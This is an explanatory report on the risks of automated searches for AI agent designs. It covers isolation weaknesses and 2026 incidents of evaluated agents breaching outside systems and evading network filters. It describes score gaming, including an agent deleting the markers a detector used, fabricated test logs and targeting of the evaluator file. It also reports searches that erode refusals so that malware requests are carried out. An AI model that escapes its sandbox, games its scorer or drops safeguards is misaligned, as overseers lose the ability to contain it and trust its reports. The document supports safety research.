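They also ran every discovered agent five times on the 60 test questions, for another 7,500 runs. That makes 10,000 runs of generated designs, not counting attempts that crashed and needed repair. The whole experiment cost about $500, or about five cents per run.

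Now suppose that each candidate has a probability $p$ of doing damage at some point during its evaluation, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of $n$ candidates does damage is

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

If we assume, for illustration, that $p$ is 1%, the chance is 22% for 25 candidates and 87% for 200. If $p$ is 0.1%, the figures are 2.5% and 18%. To keep the chance below 5% over 200 candidates, $p$ would have to be no higher than about 1 in 3,900.

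A search without incidents is limited evidence that the generated code is safe. If 11% of candidates were dangerous, about one search in twenty would still run 25 candidates without any damage. Even 200 harmless candidates in a row would only rule out rates above about 1.5%, with about 95% confidence.

The candidates also aren't independent, because the meta agent reads earlier designs and reuses parts of them. For a given average $p$, this copying makes a search less likely to do any damage but more likely to do damage repeatedly. If all 25 candidates shared the same code, the chance of an incident would be 1% instead of 22%, but in that 1% of cases all 25 would be dangerous.

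Some faults also appear only under particular conditions. In the ARC experiment, each design ran 400 times, 100 for validation and 300 for the test. A design that does damage once in every 1,000 runs would have a 67% chance of getting through both stages without an incident. A company that then ran it 10,000 times a day would see about ten incidents a day.

### Stated precautions and default settings

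Besides running all generated code in containers, Hu and colleagues inspected it by hand for harmful behaviour and put warnings in their public code.

Their view that openly malicious code was "highly unlikely" was a reasonable judgement about GPT-4 writing question-answering agents in 2024. Almost the same sentence appears in the 2025 repository for the Darwin Gödel Machine and in the notice for HyperAgents. Both apply it to their own models and settings, but neither gives new evidence for it, and models have become much more capable since 2024.

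Hu and colleagues don't say whether they inspected designs before or after running them. Their published algorithm goes straight from writing a design to evaluating it, with no step for human review. Reading 25 short programs afterwards is feasible and could catch a dangerous design before anyone uses it, but it can't undo a deletion the design made during evaluation.

In the public repository for ADAS, Hu and colleagues tell users to create a Python environment, add an OpenAI key to the shell's settings, and run the search as an ordinary Python program. The Python environment keeps package versions separate but doesn't restrict access to files or the network, and the instructions don't include a container step. Hu and colleagues warn that the program runs untrusted code, and leave the user to accept the risk.

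The default therefore doesn't match the isolation that the paper describes. Hu and colleagues' account could still be right, since they may have run the whole program in a container for their experiments. But someone who follows the public instructions and then cites the paper's precautions would be describing protection they don't have.

Zhang and colleagues require Docker, a program for running containers, for the Darwin Gödel Machine and have users check that it works before they start. This is consistent with Sakana AI's *The Darwin Gödel Machine*, which describes sandboxed self-modification and evaluation under human supervision, with strict limits on web access. The setup instructions do not describe those limits, so users can't tell from them which sites an agent could reach.

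That setup stores API keys in a file that the shell loads at startup, so any program started from that shell can read them. The instructions for fixing a permission error have users add themselves to the computer's Docker group. This amounts to administrator access, because a member can start a container that has access to the host's files. The outer search program runs with that membership, so generated code that escaped its container into the user's account could take over the machine.

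AFlow's published code is part of MetaGPT, a framework for building agents. In Zhang and colleagues' instructions, users configure a model, choose a dataset and start the search with a single Python command. The instructions include no step for running the code in a container and no warning about generated code.

*FoundationAgents MetaGPT 0.8.1 Code Injection (CWE-94)*, a submission to the VulDB catalogue of software flaws, reports that AFlow checks a model's answers on two programming benchmarks by running them directly on the host computer, with no isolation. *CVE-2026-5970 Detail*, an entry in the US government's National Vulnerability Database (NVD), lists this as a code injection flaw in MetaGPT up to version 0.8.1. Someone had reported the flaw to the project early on, but the project had not responded when NVD published that description.

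A second submission, VulDB's *deepwisdom MetaGPT v0.8.1 Remote command execution*, concerns an AFlow operator that writes and runs a program to answer a question. This operator does filter the code and block some packages first, but according to the submission, the filter can be bypassed. OSV's *CVE-2026-4515* (2026) records a flaw in the same part of AFlow and rates it low severity, at 2.1 out of 10.

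These reports concern programs that the base model writes while answering questions, so they don't establish how AFlow loads the workflows its meta agent writes. The low rating is for an attack by an outsider who already has some access and wants to inject code. But a search normally generates code and runs it thousands of times, so destructive code can run without an outsider.

### What isolation does and does not stop

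The least secure way to run a candidate is in the same process as the search program. The two share memory, so the candidate can read the program's keys and replace its functions, including the one that calculates the score. Filters on the code help against simple mistakes, but Python offers many ways to do the same thing, so a list of forbidden commands will probably miss some.

A container gives the code its own set of files and its own view of running programs, so a mistaken delete command destroys the container's files and not the researcher's. The search can also start each candidate from the same clean state, which prevents one candidate from leaving files behind for the next. HyperAgents removes its container and resets the code inside it after every generation.

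According to Mintlify's documentation for HyperAgents, a container is not a complete security boundary. Code in a container can still make network requests, fill its available disk space, and change any host folder the operator has shared with it. Containers also use the host's kernel, the core of the operating system that controls access to the hardware, so a kernel flaw could let code escape.

Secrets can also get into the container by accident. HyperAgents copies its entire repository there, so the documentation warns against keeping credentials in the repository. It suggests putting API keys in a settings file and excluding that file from version control. This keeps the keys out of the project's published history, but Docker uses a separate exclusion list, so the keys still go into the container if the settings file is in the repository and isn't on Docker's list.

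A virtual machine simulates a whole computer with its own kernel. Code inside it can reach the host directly only by exploiting a flaw in the simulation software, which usually exposes much less to attack than a shared kernel does. The documentation for HyperAgents recommends using a virtual machine or a separate computer that holds no sensitive data, in addition to the container. But if an operator gives a virtual machine a network connection and a valid key, the code inside can misuse both without escaping.

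A network allow-list blocks all connections except those to named destinations. For an agent that only solves mathematics problems, the list might contain only the model provider. An allow-list cannot prevent misuse of a permitted destination. For example, an agent could send data to a code-sharing site as well as download from it. The agent can also reach the web indirectly if the provider's model has its own web search. Agents that browse the web are harder to restrict, though an architecture search could test them on saved copies of pages.

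The operator can limit the damage from a stolen key by issuing one that expires after an hour and works only for one model. A safer option is to keep the key in a small program outside the sandbox that forwards approved requests, so the candidate never sees it. Neither measure stops a candidate from making harmful or wasteful requests that the key allows.

Limits on time, memory, disk space and spending stop runaway loops if the operating system or the model provider enforces them from outside the agent's code. Spending needs a limit for the whole search as well as for each run. A cap of $1 per run would be 20 times the average cost in the ARC experiment, but 10,000 runs that all reached it would cost $10,000. These limits don't prevent damage that is quick and cheap, such as deleting a folder, which may take less than a second.

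The meta agent needs isolation too. In Meta-Harness, the proposer uses a command line to read the code and logs of earlier candidates. Those logs can contain any text a candidate read, including a hostile web page's instructions, which the proposer might follow. If the candidates run in containers but the proposer runs on the researcher's own computer, an attacker could bypass the containers through those logs.

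A person can also stop the search between generations. The HyperAgents documentation suggests reading the code changes after each generation, stopping if one looks dangerous, and trying new settings for five generations or fewer at first. A change has already run once inside the container by the time anyone reads it, but stopping the search prevents it from running again and from spreading to later designs.

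### Agents that reached outside systems in 2026

In July 2026, during a cyber-security evaluation, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026) that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through an unapproved channel. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR thought the main motive was to understand how the evaluation's scorer worked.

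Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that three of its models had breached three real organisations during evaluations going back to April. Anadolu Agency, in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026), reported that the evaluations were misconfigured and that one model's malicious software had run on 15 systems.

In a later failure, during training, an OpenAI agent got past a network filter on 20 September and queried an outside chatbot, according to Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). OpenAI stopped the affected training run.

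None of these incidents was a search for better agent designs. The July disclosures also came from cyber-security evaluations, which give models tasks about attacking computer systems, so the models were more likely to attack something than a meta agent would be when looking for a better way to do mathematics. These incidents are therefore not a sound basis for estimating $p$ for a search like ADAS.

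They are much better evidence about isolation. OpenAI and Anthropic both have security teams and strong reasons to contain such tests, yet their agents reached systems that the tests should have isolated them from. A small research group that starts a search from a public repository is unlikely to do better, although its models may try less hard to get out.

The 2024 judgement that malicious code was highly unlikely is therefore a poor reason to skip isolation when the meta agent is a model from 2026. It also makes sense to plan for the isolation to fail. If a search runs on a separate machine with no private data and a key that can spend at most $500, code that escapes its container will find little there to steal or destroy. The code could still use the machine's network connection to harm others, so the allow-list should be enforced from outside that machine.

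## Designs that raise the score without doing the task

Even inside a sandbox, the code that a search tests helps produce its own score, and a design can sometimes raise that score without getting better at the task. This is score gaming, which papers also call reward hacking or objective hacking.

A design can raise its score without doing the task even if the meta agent has no intent to cheat. The search keeps whatever scores well, so a fault in the measurement can help a design survive as much as a real improvement does.

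### Why selection makes a rare trick common

Suppose that designs that do a task score between 40% and 60%, and that one candidate in 100 contains a trick that scores 100% without doing the task. An engineer who writes one design has a 1% chance of including the trick. A search that generates 60 candidates has about a 45% chance of including it at least once. If the trick appears, the search selects it, because no design that does the task scores as high.

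The repeated runs that Meta Agent Search and AFlow use to filter out luck don't help, because a trick can work every time.

The trick can also spread to later designs. According to *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* (2026), which presents the Vesper search system, a single solution with a gamed score can dominate the choice of parents and make the rest of the search meaningless. The same could happen in AFlow and the Darwin Gödel Machine, which favour high-scoring parents, and in Meta Agent Search, where a design with a false 100% score in the archive would look like the one to imitate.

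*SpecBench* (2026) tracked gaming by coding agents at each step of a search and found that extra steps did not reliably remove it. Severe cases, at the 90th percentile, persisted throughout and often got worse. The typical amount of gaming stayed flatter when the search kept its best candidate so far. These searches produced programs rather than agent designs, but like searches for agent designs, they tried many candidates against a set of tests.

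### Three forms of gaming

A design might raise its score by altering the measurement, for example by editing the evaluator, changing the stored scores, or tampering with a log that the evaluator reads. The score may then no longer measure performance on the task.

A meta agent can also write answers into a design. If it sees the correct answers to 20 questions used in the search in the logs, it can copy them into the design's prompt. It may also include less specific information, such as the kind of bug that most of the search tasks contain. The evaluator works properly and the design solves those tasks, but it does badly on others.

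A design can exploit a loophole in the scoring rule without changing the evaluator or knowing the answers. The rule gives credit for something other than the task, so the exploit works on new tasks too. The strict HotpotQA scorer that Kim and colleagues examined gives a design a higher score for shortening answers that were already correct, and a safety score that counts refusals rises when an agent refuses everything. Whether a change counts as gaming depends on what the score was supposed to measure, since some users would welcome shorter answers.

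Some tricks fall between these forms. AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system, uses language models to improve programs by repeatedly mutating and scoring them. In *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of people using it for mathematics, one user reported that the system had created a new type of list and changed the meaning of its length. If a scorer rewards short lists, such a list could hold a thousand items and return a length of zero. The scorer's code would be intact, but the length operation it relies on would no longer do what its author assumed.

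### The removed markers in the Darwin Gödel Machine

Zhang and colleagues noticed that when Claude 3.5 Sonnet had a very long history to read, it sometimes wrote out a tool call and its result as ordinary text instead of calling the tool. In one log it reported that six database tests for the web framework Django had passed in 0.001 seconds, though none of them had run. It then explained what each test had verified and said the tests were fast because they used a stand-in for the real database program. According to Sakana AI, fake logs like this became part of the agent's history, so the agent later treated its changes as tested.

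Sakana AI lists the fake logs as an example of reward hacking. The paper's term, "hallucination", is more accurate, because SWE-bench scores a fix by running its own tests, so a made-up log can't change the result. The reward hacking began when Zhang and colleagues turned hallucination into a score and used the search to improve it.

The search ran for 150 iterations and tested every agent on only three SWE-bench tasks, on the assumption that an agent that faked tool calls on one task would probably do so on others. An agent could score up to one point for having no faked tool calls in its logs and, if it had none, up to one more for using tools every time it called Claude.

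To detect faked tool calls, the agent's code added special markers to the log whenever a tool ran. If the markers also appeared in text that Claude wrote, Claude was imitating a tool call instead of making one. The functions that checked for this were hidden from the agent while it rewrote its code, and it was instructed not to change the markers.

One agent, number 96, scored 1.67, the second-highest score in the search. With three tasks, that could mean full marks on two and half marks on the third. Its ancestors had improved the logging of tool use, and the search had then produced several remedies, such as deleting a faked tool call from Claude's text when no tool had run. Zhang and colleagues count this agent as a partial, honest solution. Deleting a faked call stops it from misleading the agent later, but it also removes what the detector looks for, so an honest repair can closely resemble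 a trick here.

Agent 114 got a perfect 2.0 after only two modifications, although Claude was still faking tool calls. In the second modification, the agent removed the code that wrote the markers and recorded the same information (the tool's name, input and result) in a different format. A comment in the new code reads "Use structured format instead of text markers". The detector looked for those markers, so without them it could not detect faked tool calls.

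The change looks like routine tidying, and the published code does not prove that the model meant to defeat the detector. The model had not seen the checking functions, but it had been told to leave the markers alone. The search would have ranked the agent first whether or not the model meant to do this.

Sakana AI credits the discovery to the archive, which records every change from parent to child. Someone who read only the final code of agent 114 would have seen an ordinary logging function, but comparing it with the parent's code shows that the marker lines were deleted. The perfect score also gave reviewers a good reason to check the lineage, which was short enough to read quickly. A trick that raised the score from 1.3 to 1.5 somewhere in a chain of 20 changes would be much easier to miss.

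Zhang and colleagues also found that gaming was less frequent when the checking functions were hidden from the agent, although they give no rates. Hiding the functions did not prevent gaming, because the markers were still in code that the agent could edit. An evaluator could avoid this weakness by recording tool calls outside the agent, for instance in the program that passes requests to the model.

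### Perfect scores in Harmony Harness

In *Harmony Harness*, Yu, Miculicich and colleagues (2026) encountered gaming while searching for designs that write secure code. Their main benchmark, SecRepoBench, removes a section of code from a real C or C++ project and asks the agent to fill it in. Unit tests check whether the result works, and a known exploit checks whether it is secure. On the 30 tasks used in the search, the starting design produced code that was both working and secure 46.7% of the time.

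In one variant of the search, the meta agent could read the grader's raw error output, and the search accepted any new design that passed at least as many of the functional tests as before. The scores from this search were 100% for working code, secure code, and both together. Yu and colleagues inspected the code the winning design had written and found that it was not secure.

The scoring files were protected throughout this run, so the design had not rewritten the grader. Yu and colleagues blame the acceptance rule, which relied on scores from the same tasks the meta agent was trying to improve on. They don't explain how insecure code got past the exploits, so it is hard to say whether the design contained answers or used a loophole. Such a test has a known weakness in that it runs only one attack per task, and code can block that attack while remaining open to others.

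Running the Darwin Gödel Machine's published code on the same benchmark produced clearer examples of written-in answers. One design treated every task as a program reading past the end of a block of memory while decoding text, and based every repair on that. Another included a series of fixes, all for a write past the end of a block. A third was built around one specific mistake in reserving memory for text. Each assumption was right often enough on the search tasks for the design to survive. The best design from these runs gained 20 points in security on the search tasks and nothing on tasks with other types of crash.

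Yu and colleagues also deliberately switched off their protections. The agent immediately targeted `evaluate.py`, the file that calculates the score, and the run then reported 100% on every measure. They add that the published code for Meta-Harness has no hard constraint to prevent this. The marker case shows the limits of relying on its written instructions to the proposer. This single deliberate test doesn't establish how often a search would do the same, but it does show that a current model will target the scoring file if nothing prevents it.

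### Protecting the evaluator

Each of the common defences is aimed at one form of gaming and has little effect on the others.

| Defence | Altered measurement | Answers written in | Loophole in the scoring rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restoring the evaluator's files after each edit | Catches changes to those files, but not to logs that the design produces | Misses | Misses |
| Reverting edits outside permitted folders | Catches edits to an evaluator stored elsewhere | Misses | Misses |
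| Requiring the parent's self-tests to survive | Catches the removal of a feature that a test covers | Misses | Misses |
| Adding reference answers after the agent has finished | Misses | Catches answers read during the run, but not facts learned in earlier rounds | Misses |
| Testing on unseen tasks | Catches it only if a clean evaluator does the scoring | Catches most of it | Misses if the same rule scores both sets |

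Yu and colleagues' system runs every evaluation in a container that has no network connection and holds neither the solutions nor the held-out tasks. The meta agent may rewrite the entire design, but the search saves a copy of the evaluator, the task definitions and the tests before each edit and restores them afterwards to undo any changes the agent made to them.

This would not have caught agent 114, which left the scoring functions alone and changed the log they read. File protection works when the evaluator observes the result directly, for example by running tests on the finished program, but it is much weaker when the evaluator relies on the design to report what it did.

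Yu and colleagues also divide edits into three types: tools, skills and prompts, and control flow. Each type of edit may change only its own folders, and the search reverts changes made elsewhere. The editing software enforces this limit, so it doesn't depend on the meta agent following a prompt. The limit helps keep edits focused and gives the evaluator a second layer of protection, but it wouldn't prevent an edit that adds a list of memorised answers to the prompts folder.

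Designs in this system include self-tests, small programs that check whether the design still works. The starting design's self-test runs the agent with a scripted stand-in for the model and checks that the agent finishes within its budget and modifies the program it was asked to work on. A new design must pass its self-tests before the search scores it. Since the tests are part of the design, the meta agent could get past a failing test by deleting it. The search therefore checks that every named assertion in the parent's tests still exists in the child.

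A rule like that could have stopped the marker removal if someone had written a self-test requiring the markers. Agent 114 would have failed that test and could not have deleted it. But the check only confirms that the assertion is still there. A design could keep the assertion and change the surrounding code so that it always passes.

### Hidden answers and unseen tasks

Withholding the answers from an agent makes it less likely to copy them. *Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses with the Agent as Its Own Optimizer* (2026) adds the reference answers and grading tests to the environment only after the agent has finished. Every task description also forbids taking answers from published solutions, official patches or evaluation files. The timing is the stronger measure because it keeps the agent from reading the added files even if it ignores the prompt.

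The meta agent can still learn a great deal about the search set over many rounds, because it needs to know which tasks failed and why. The main defence is to test the final design on unseen tasks. *Evo-Bench* (Huang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) let models improve a minimal agent using feedback from 160 tasks, then froze the final design and scored it on 448 others. GPT-5.6 Sol raised the score on the unseen tasks from 29.7 to 46.3, a gain that memorised answers to the 160 visible tasks could not explain.

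The visible and unseen tasks came from the same five benchmarks and used the same graders. A language model does all the grading on four of those benchmarks and part of it on the fifth. If a design produced answers that the grader scored higher even though they were no better, it would have kept its advantage on the unseen tasks. There is no sign that this happened, but testing on unseen tasks could not rule it out. A different grader, or a person reading a sample of the answers, would be a better test.

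A sensible scoring rule can still have a loophole. Yu and colleagues leave a task out of the results if it fails because of a problem with the testing infrastructure, such as a download error or an overloaded processor. This is fair as long as the design can't influence those failures. But if a design that solves 14 of 30 tasks (46.7%) could make ten of its failures look like infrastructure problems, its score would rise to 14 out of 20 (70%). Nothing suggests that any design did this, but a held-out set scored under the same rule would not reveal it.

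### Reviewing candidates for tricks

A reviewer who reads the code can, in principle, spot any form of gaming. In Vesper, a separate agent examines each candidate that passes evaluation and decides whether it solves the problem or exploits the evaluator. Flagged candidates cannot become parents in the search, which stops a known trick from spreading.

However, the reviewer has to recognise the trick. AlphaEvolve's developers gave a critique agent a list of common tricks and had it examine each experiment before the search began. According to *Intentmaking and Sensemaking*, the agent was good at finding the common problems, but new tricks still emerged regularly during the search. One user complained about how much effort it took to close the loopholes.

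Yu and colleagues use a language model to judge whether an edit is too closely fitted to the search tasks. They give the model the edit and the diagnosis behind it, but not the failed runs that prompted the edit, and it returns a risk score between 0 and 1. When they included the failed runs, almost any edit that addressed a real failure seemed justified, and the model accepted everything.

Yu and colleagues designed a test of what this judge can detect. They take five real designs and insert one known fault at a time, from obvious ones, such as a list of task names, to subtle ones, such as advice that holds only for the mix of bugs in the search set. To measure false alarms, they also insert harmless edits that look suspicious, such as a comment that names the benchmark. They plan 240 judgements but give no detection rates, so the test provides no evidence yet that the judge works. They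 also acknowledge that planted faults can test only for tricks that someone has already thought of.

### Selecting on scores that the agent can't see

Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*, describe AIDE², a system that searches for better research agents and has a selection rule that guards against inflated scores. Each agent's job is to improve a piece of code against a score. While it works, the agent sees a public score for each version of the code. When it has finished, the system grades the agent's chosen version on private data. A new agent replaces the current best only if its average private grade is higher, so inflating the public score alone does not get an agent selected.

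Over eight days, the search tried 99 rewrites and accepted seven. Srikanth and colleagues then measured reward hacking on a family of tasks that had played no part in the selection, which involved writing low-level code for AI hardware. The reward hacking rate fell from 55% for the starting agent to 32% during the run, compared with 39% for an agent that the company's engineers had developed over two years.

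This is good evidence that a search doesn't have to produce agents that game more, even when nobody scores them for honesty. But it comes from one run on one family of tasks, and comparing earlier and later agents can't establish that the private grades caused the drop. An agent that is better at finding real improvements may have less need to game. The improved agent also still gamed 32% of the time.

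The agents under test can't see the private grades, but the meta agent reads them after every round, so over 99 rewrites it could gradually fit its designs to the private data too. Srikanth and colleagues recognise that these grades can't show whether the gains carry over to new tasks, so they also tested the agents on four outside benchmarks. The final agent matched or beat the engineers' agent on all four.

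## How safety is lost when only task performance is scored

A search can make agents less safe even when nobody tampers with the score and every design solves its tasks honestly. When only task performance counts, a design that has stopped refusing harmful requests can outrank one that still refuses them.

### When a safety check costs points

The numbers in this example are invented for illustration. A design solves 80% of the ordinary, harmless tasks in a search set. An engineer adds a safety check that stops the agent before it does anything risky, and the check wrongly blocks 3% of those tasks. If it blocks tasks the design would have solved as often as tasks it would have failed, the score falls to

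$$0.80 \times 0.97 = 0.776$$

Out of 1,000 tasks, the safety check blocks 30, including 24 that the design would have solved. The search set contains no harmful requests, so the check can only lower the score. A candidate without the check scores 80% instead of 77.6%, and the search keeps that candidate.

Even a well-built safety check can lower a design's score. Some checks ask a person for permission, and an automated benchmark usually has nobody to give it. A check that calls a model also makes each run more expensive. In a search that ranks designs on both accuracy and cost, a design with such a check is worse on both than the same design without it, so it drops off the Pareto front.

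The meta agent may also remove the check on purpose. If it reads execution traces, as in Meta-Harness, it will find tasks that failed only because the check blocked them. The search set has no tasks where the check could prevent harm, so the meta agent will find no evidence of its benefit, and removing it will look like an ordinary bug fix.

If each design is scored on only a few runs, the check might survive by luck. Suppose the evaluator scores each design on 100 runs, as Hu and colleagues did in their ARC search. If the runs are independent, each score has a standard error of about 4 points, so the design without the check scores higher only about two times in three. With 1,000 runs, it scores higher about nine times in ten. So measuring performance more precisely makes the search more likely to remove the check.

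Now suppose the team adds harmful requests to the search set and counts a refusal as a correct answer. The design refuses 40% of them without the check and 90% with it. If harmful requests make up a share $q$ of the set, the check raises the score when

$$0.776(1-q) + 0.90q > 0.80(1-q) + 0.40q \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad q > \frac{0.024}{0.024 + 0.50} \approx 4.6\%$$

In a set of 30 tasks, two harmful requests would be enough to offset the check's loss on ordinary tasks, but one would not. In general, a check that lowers the average score by $c$ on ordinary tasks and raises it by $g$ on harmful ones breaks even when harmful requests make up $c/(c+g)$ of the set.

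| Illustration | Loss on ordinary tasks | Gain on harmful requests | Share of harmful requests needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The check described above | 2.4 points | 50 points | 4.6% |
| The check blocks 10% of ordinary tasks | 8 points | 50 points | 13.8% |
| The design already refuses 85% without the check | 2.4 points | 5 points | 32.4% |

The last row shows that a check is harder to justify by its effect on the score when the base model is already fairly careful. Dropping the check may be reasonable if the remaining harmful requests are minor. But an average score counts one deleted database the same as one unsolved puzzle, so a search that selects on it could also drop a check that prevents rare disasters.

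Some safety checks also improve performance on ordinary tasks. A step that tests code before the agent submits it might catch both bugs and security flaws, so a search would tend to keep it. The search is most likely to drop checks that help only with requests missing from the search set.

### What AFlow did to refusals

In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) measured safety before and after a search that scored only performance. They used AFlow with Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct as the base model. The starting workflow had a single step, which sent the problem to the model and returned its answer. The search ran for 20 iterations on part of HumanEval, a set of short programming exercises, and they kept the workflow that did best on the HumanEval test set. The search raised accuracy on the validation exercises from 81.6% to 93.3%.

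They then gave both workflows the 160 requests for malicious code in RedCode-Gen, a benchmark covering eight categories of malware. The refusal rate fell from 36.3% to 5.6%, and the attack success rate rose from 54.4% to 83.1%. The table shows these results as numbers of requests and includes a repair that Shao and colleagues tried afterwards.

| Outcome for 160 harmful requests | Starting workflow | After the search | After the repair |
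|---|---|---|---|
| Refused | 58 (36.3%) | 9 (5.6%) | 21 (13.1%) |
| Carried out | 87 (54.4%) | 133 (83.1%) | 124 (77.5%) |
| Neither | 15 | 18 | 15 |

Refusals fell by 31 points, with a margin of error of about 8 points, so the choice of requests can't explain the drop. The search also did little to help the agent with requests it had previously tried and failed to carry out, since the number of outcomes in the "neither" row barely changed. The workflow produced working malware in 46 more cases because it refused 49 fewer requests.

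The starting workflow had no safety check to delete, and its only protection was the base model's tendency to refuse. The new workflow also looked harmless. It asked the model for three independent answers, then had it choose one in a final "ensemble" step.

Shao and colleagues trace the problem to that final step, and illustrate it with a request for a program that takes orders from a remote server and sends spam. All three answers complied. Two only printed a message claiming to have contacted the server before sending the emails, while the third included code to connect to it and receive commands. The ensemble step instructed the model to pick the most consistent solution. It chose the third because that answer followed the requested steps most fully, even though the other two were similar to each other.

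Choosing the answer that meets the most requirements in the description works well for a programming exercise, because that answer is more likely to pass the tests. But when the task is to write malware, the same rule selects the most complete malware.

### How combining answers can remove refusals

The spam example shows how the ensemble step can make the output more harmful. It doesn't show how refusals disappear, because none of the three answers was a refusal. But the same preference could plausibly eliminate refusals too, since a refusal contains no code and will usually look like the worst solution to a programming problem.

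We can estimate how large this effect might be. Suppose each answer has the 36.3% chance of being a refusal that the starting workflow had, and that the three answers are independent. As with the voting and retry rules described earlier, the final refusal rate depends on how the workflow combines them:

| Rule for combining three answers | Refusal rate |
|---|---|
| Refuse if any answer is a refusal | 74.1% |
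| Refuse if at least two answers are refusals | 29.9% |
| Refuse only if all three answers are refusals | 4.8% |

These three rules would get about the same score on HumanEval, because the model has little reason to refuse an ordinary programming exercise. A search on HumanEval therefore provides almost no basis for choosing between them.

The measured rate of 5.6% seems to support the explanation because it is close to the 4.8% in the last row, but it may be closer than it should be if the explanation is right. A model tends to refuse some requests almost every time and others almost never, so its three answers to one request will often agree. Shao and colleagues also ran the safety test at a low temperature, which makes repeated answers more alike. If the three answers always agreed, the refusal rate would stay at 36.3% whichever rule the workflow used.

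If each answer were as likely to be a refusal as before, selection alone could not lower the refusal rate below 4.8%, and should leave it well above that. This suggests that the individual answers also became less likely to be refusals. AFlow also rewrites prompts, and a prompt tuned for programming exercises might push the model towards always writing code. Counting the refusals among the three answers before the ensemble step would show how much each change contributed.

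The attempted repair also suggests that the ensemble step is only part of the problem. Shao and colleagues added a sentence to that step's prompt telling the model to avoid unsafe or harmful solutions. Attack success fell from 83.1% to 77.5%, and refusals rose from 5.6% to 13.1%. The change recovered 12 of the 49 lost refusals and prevented 9 of the 46 additional attacks. Choosing better among the three answers doesn't help much if all of them are working malware.

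Shao and colleagues describe the repair as a patch that someone can apply only after finding the problem. Nobody knows in advance which steps a search will produce, so preventing the problem would mean putting a safety prompt in every step that might appear. They don't report how the repaired workflow did on HumanEval, so the repair's effect on performance is unknown.

### Refusals lost to advice from past tasks

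The same paper has evidence that refusals can become less common without an ensemble step. SE-Agent is a coding agent that records strategies from earlier tasks and adds them to the model's prompt for later ones. Shao and colleagues ran it with Qwen3-Coder-480B for three rounds on SWE-bench Verified, a checked subset of the SWE-bench software bugs. Its solve rate on a sample of 50 tasks rose from 46% to 60%. But on RedCode-Gen, its refusal rate fell from 99.4% to 54.4%, and attack success rose from 0.6% to 20.6%.

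The only difference was the added text about how to solve coding problems; the base model's weights stayed the same. Designs in Meta-Harness can include this kind of memory, so a search could produce the same change. Before the text was added, the model refused almost everything. If three independent answers each had a 99.4% chance of being a refusal, even the most permissive rule in the table would still refuse about 98% of requests. A very cautious base model would therefore be a good defence against the ensemble problem, but it wasn't enough against a prompt full of task advice.

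A short instruction recovered some of the lost safety. It told the agent to treat its memories only as reference and to decide for itself. Refusals rose to 66.9% and attack success fell to 13.1%, while the share of coding tasks solved stayed at 60%. Because the instruction did not raise the coding score, a search that scored only coding would not select for adding it, or for keeping it if it were already there.

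Shao and colleagues also tested a memory method on Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, the model from the AFlow experiment, and the refusal rate fell from 46.3% to 11.9%. The starting rate was ten percentage points higher than in the AFlow test, although the model and benchmark were the same. Details of the set-up can evidently change the refusal rate by that much. A ten-point change in one experiment would therefore be weak evidence of harm, but AFlow's drop was about three times as large.

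### A search that barely changed security

One of the baselines Yu and colleagues tested was a search that scored only whether code worked. They ran the published Meta-Harness code with Gemini 3.6 Flash as both the meta agent and the base model, on SecRepoBench and on BaxBench, which asks for complete web-application back ends. They measured security separately by attacking the finished code. Each benchmark had a search set and two held-out sets, one with familiar types of task and one with unfamiliar types.

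| Tasks | Secure before | Secure after | Difference in tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| SecRepoBench, search set | 56.7% | 60.0% | +1 of 30 |
| SecRepoBench, familiar | 66.7% | 60.0% | −2 of 30 |
| SecRepoBench, unfamiliar | 46.7% | 43.3% | −1 of 30 |
| BaxBench, search set | 50.0% | 53.6% | +1 of 28 |
| BaxBench, familiar | 50.0% | 53.6% | +1 of 28 |
| BaxBench, unfamiliar | 46.4% | 39.3% | −2 of 28 |

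Security rose by 3.3 and 3.6 points on the search sets and fell by 3.4 and 7.1 points on the unfamiliar tasks. Yu and colleagues present the difference as a failure of single-objective search. But one task is worth more than 3 points, so none of these changes is larger than two tasks. Across all four held-out sets, the number of secure solutions fell from 61 to 57 out of 116, a difference that chance could easily produce.

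Yu and colleagues say each figure is the average of three runs, which should reduce noise. However, every percentage in the table corresponds to a whole number of tasks, which would be unlikely if the runs had differed much. They give no margins of error, so it is hard to know how much the averaging helped.

They also claim that a design evolved for its search score did worse than the starting design on held-out tasks. The share of solutions that were both working and secure fell from 43.3% to 35.0% (from 26 to 21 of 60 tasks). They don't give separate figures for working code and secure code here, so the drop may reflect less secure code or code that failed more often.

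The functionality-only search is also a weak test of whether optimisation harms security, because it barely improved the agent's performance. On SecRepoBench, the number of tasks with working code rose by two on the search set and didn't change on either held-out set. We shouldn't expect a search with so little effect on performance to have large side effects.

The results may also differ because security and refusal relate differently to task performance. Every request in Yu and colleagues' benchmarks is legitimate, and more careful programming often makes code both more reliable and more secure. They report that better designs often improved both. When the request is for malware, an agent that gets better at doing what the user asks becomes more dangerous unless it also learns when to refuse. So a search that scores only performance probably puts refusal at greater risk than secure coding.

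### Deletion, dilution and drift

A search that scores only task performance could make an agent less safe by deleting a safety check, weakening the base model's refusals, or letting an unscored safety property drift. The evidence for each is different.

In the worked example, a check lowers the score, so the search deletes it. Yu and colleagues also note that a design could pass more tests by relaxing a verification step. But neither AFlow's starting workflow nor their own starting agent had a dedicated safety check, so these experiments couldn't have shown a search deleting one. The closest known case is agent 114 in the Darwin Gödel Machine, but it removed markers used for monitoring, which raised a faulty honesty score, not task performance.

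If a safety check reliably lowers the score and nothing rewards it, a search that works properly should tend to remove it. This argument is plausible, but these experiments don't show how often real checks lower the score enough for that to happen.

In dilution, the base model still sometimes refuses, but the design around it makes refusals less frequent or less likely to reach the user. AFlow's ensemble step is the only observed example in a design found by search, and the fall in refusals was large. A reviewer comparing the old and new AFlow workflows would have found no safeguard missing. The SE-Agent result shows a related effect from added text, in an agent that learned from past tasks but did not search over designs.

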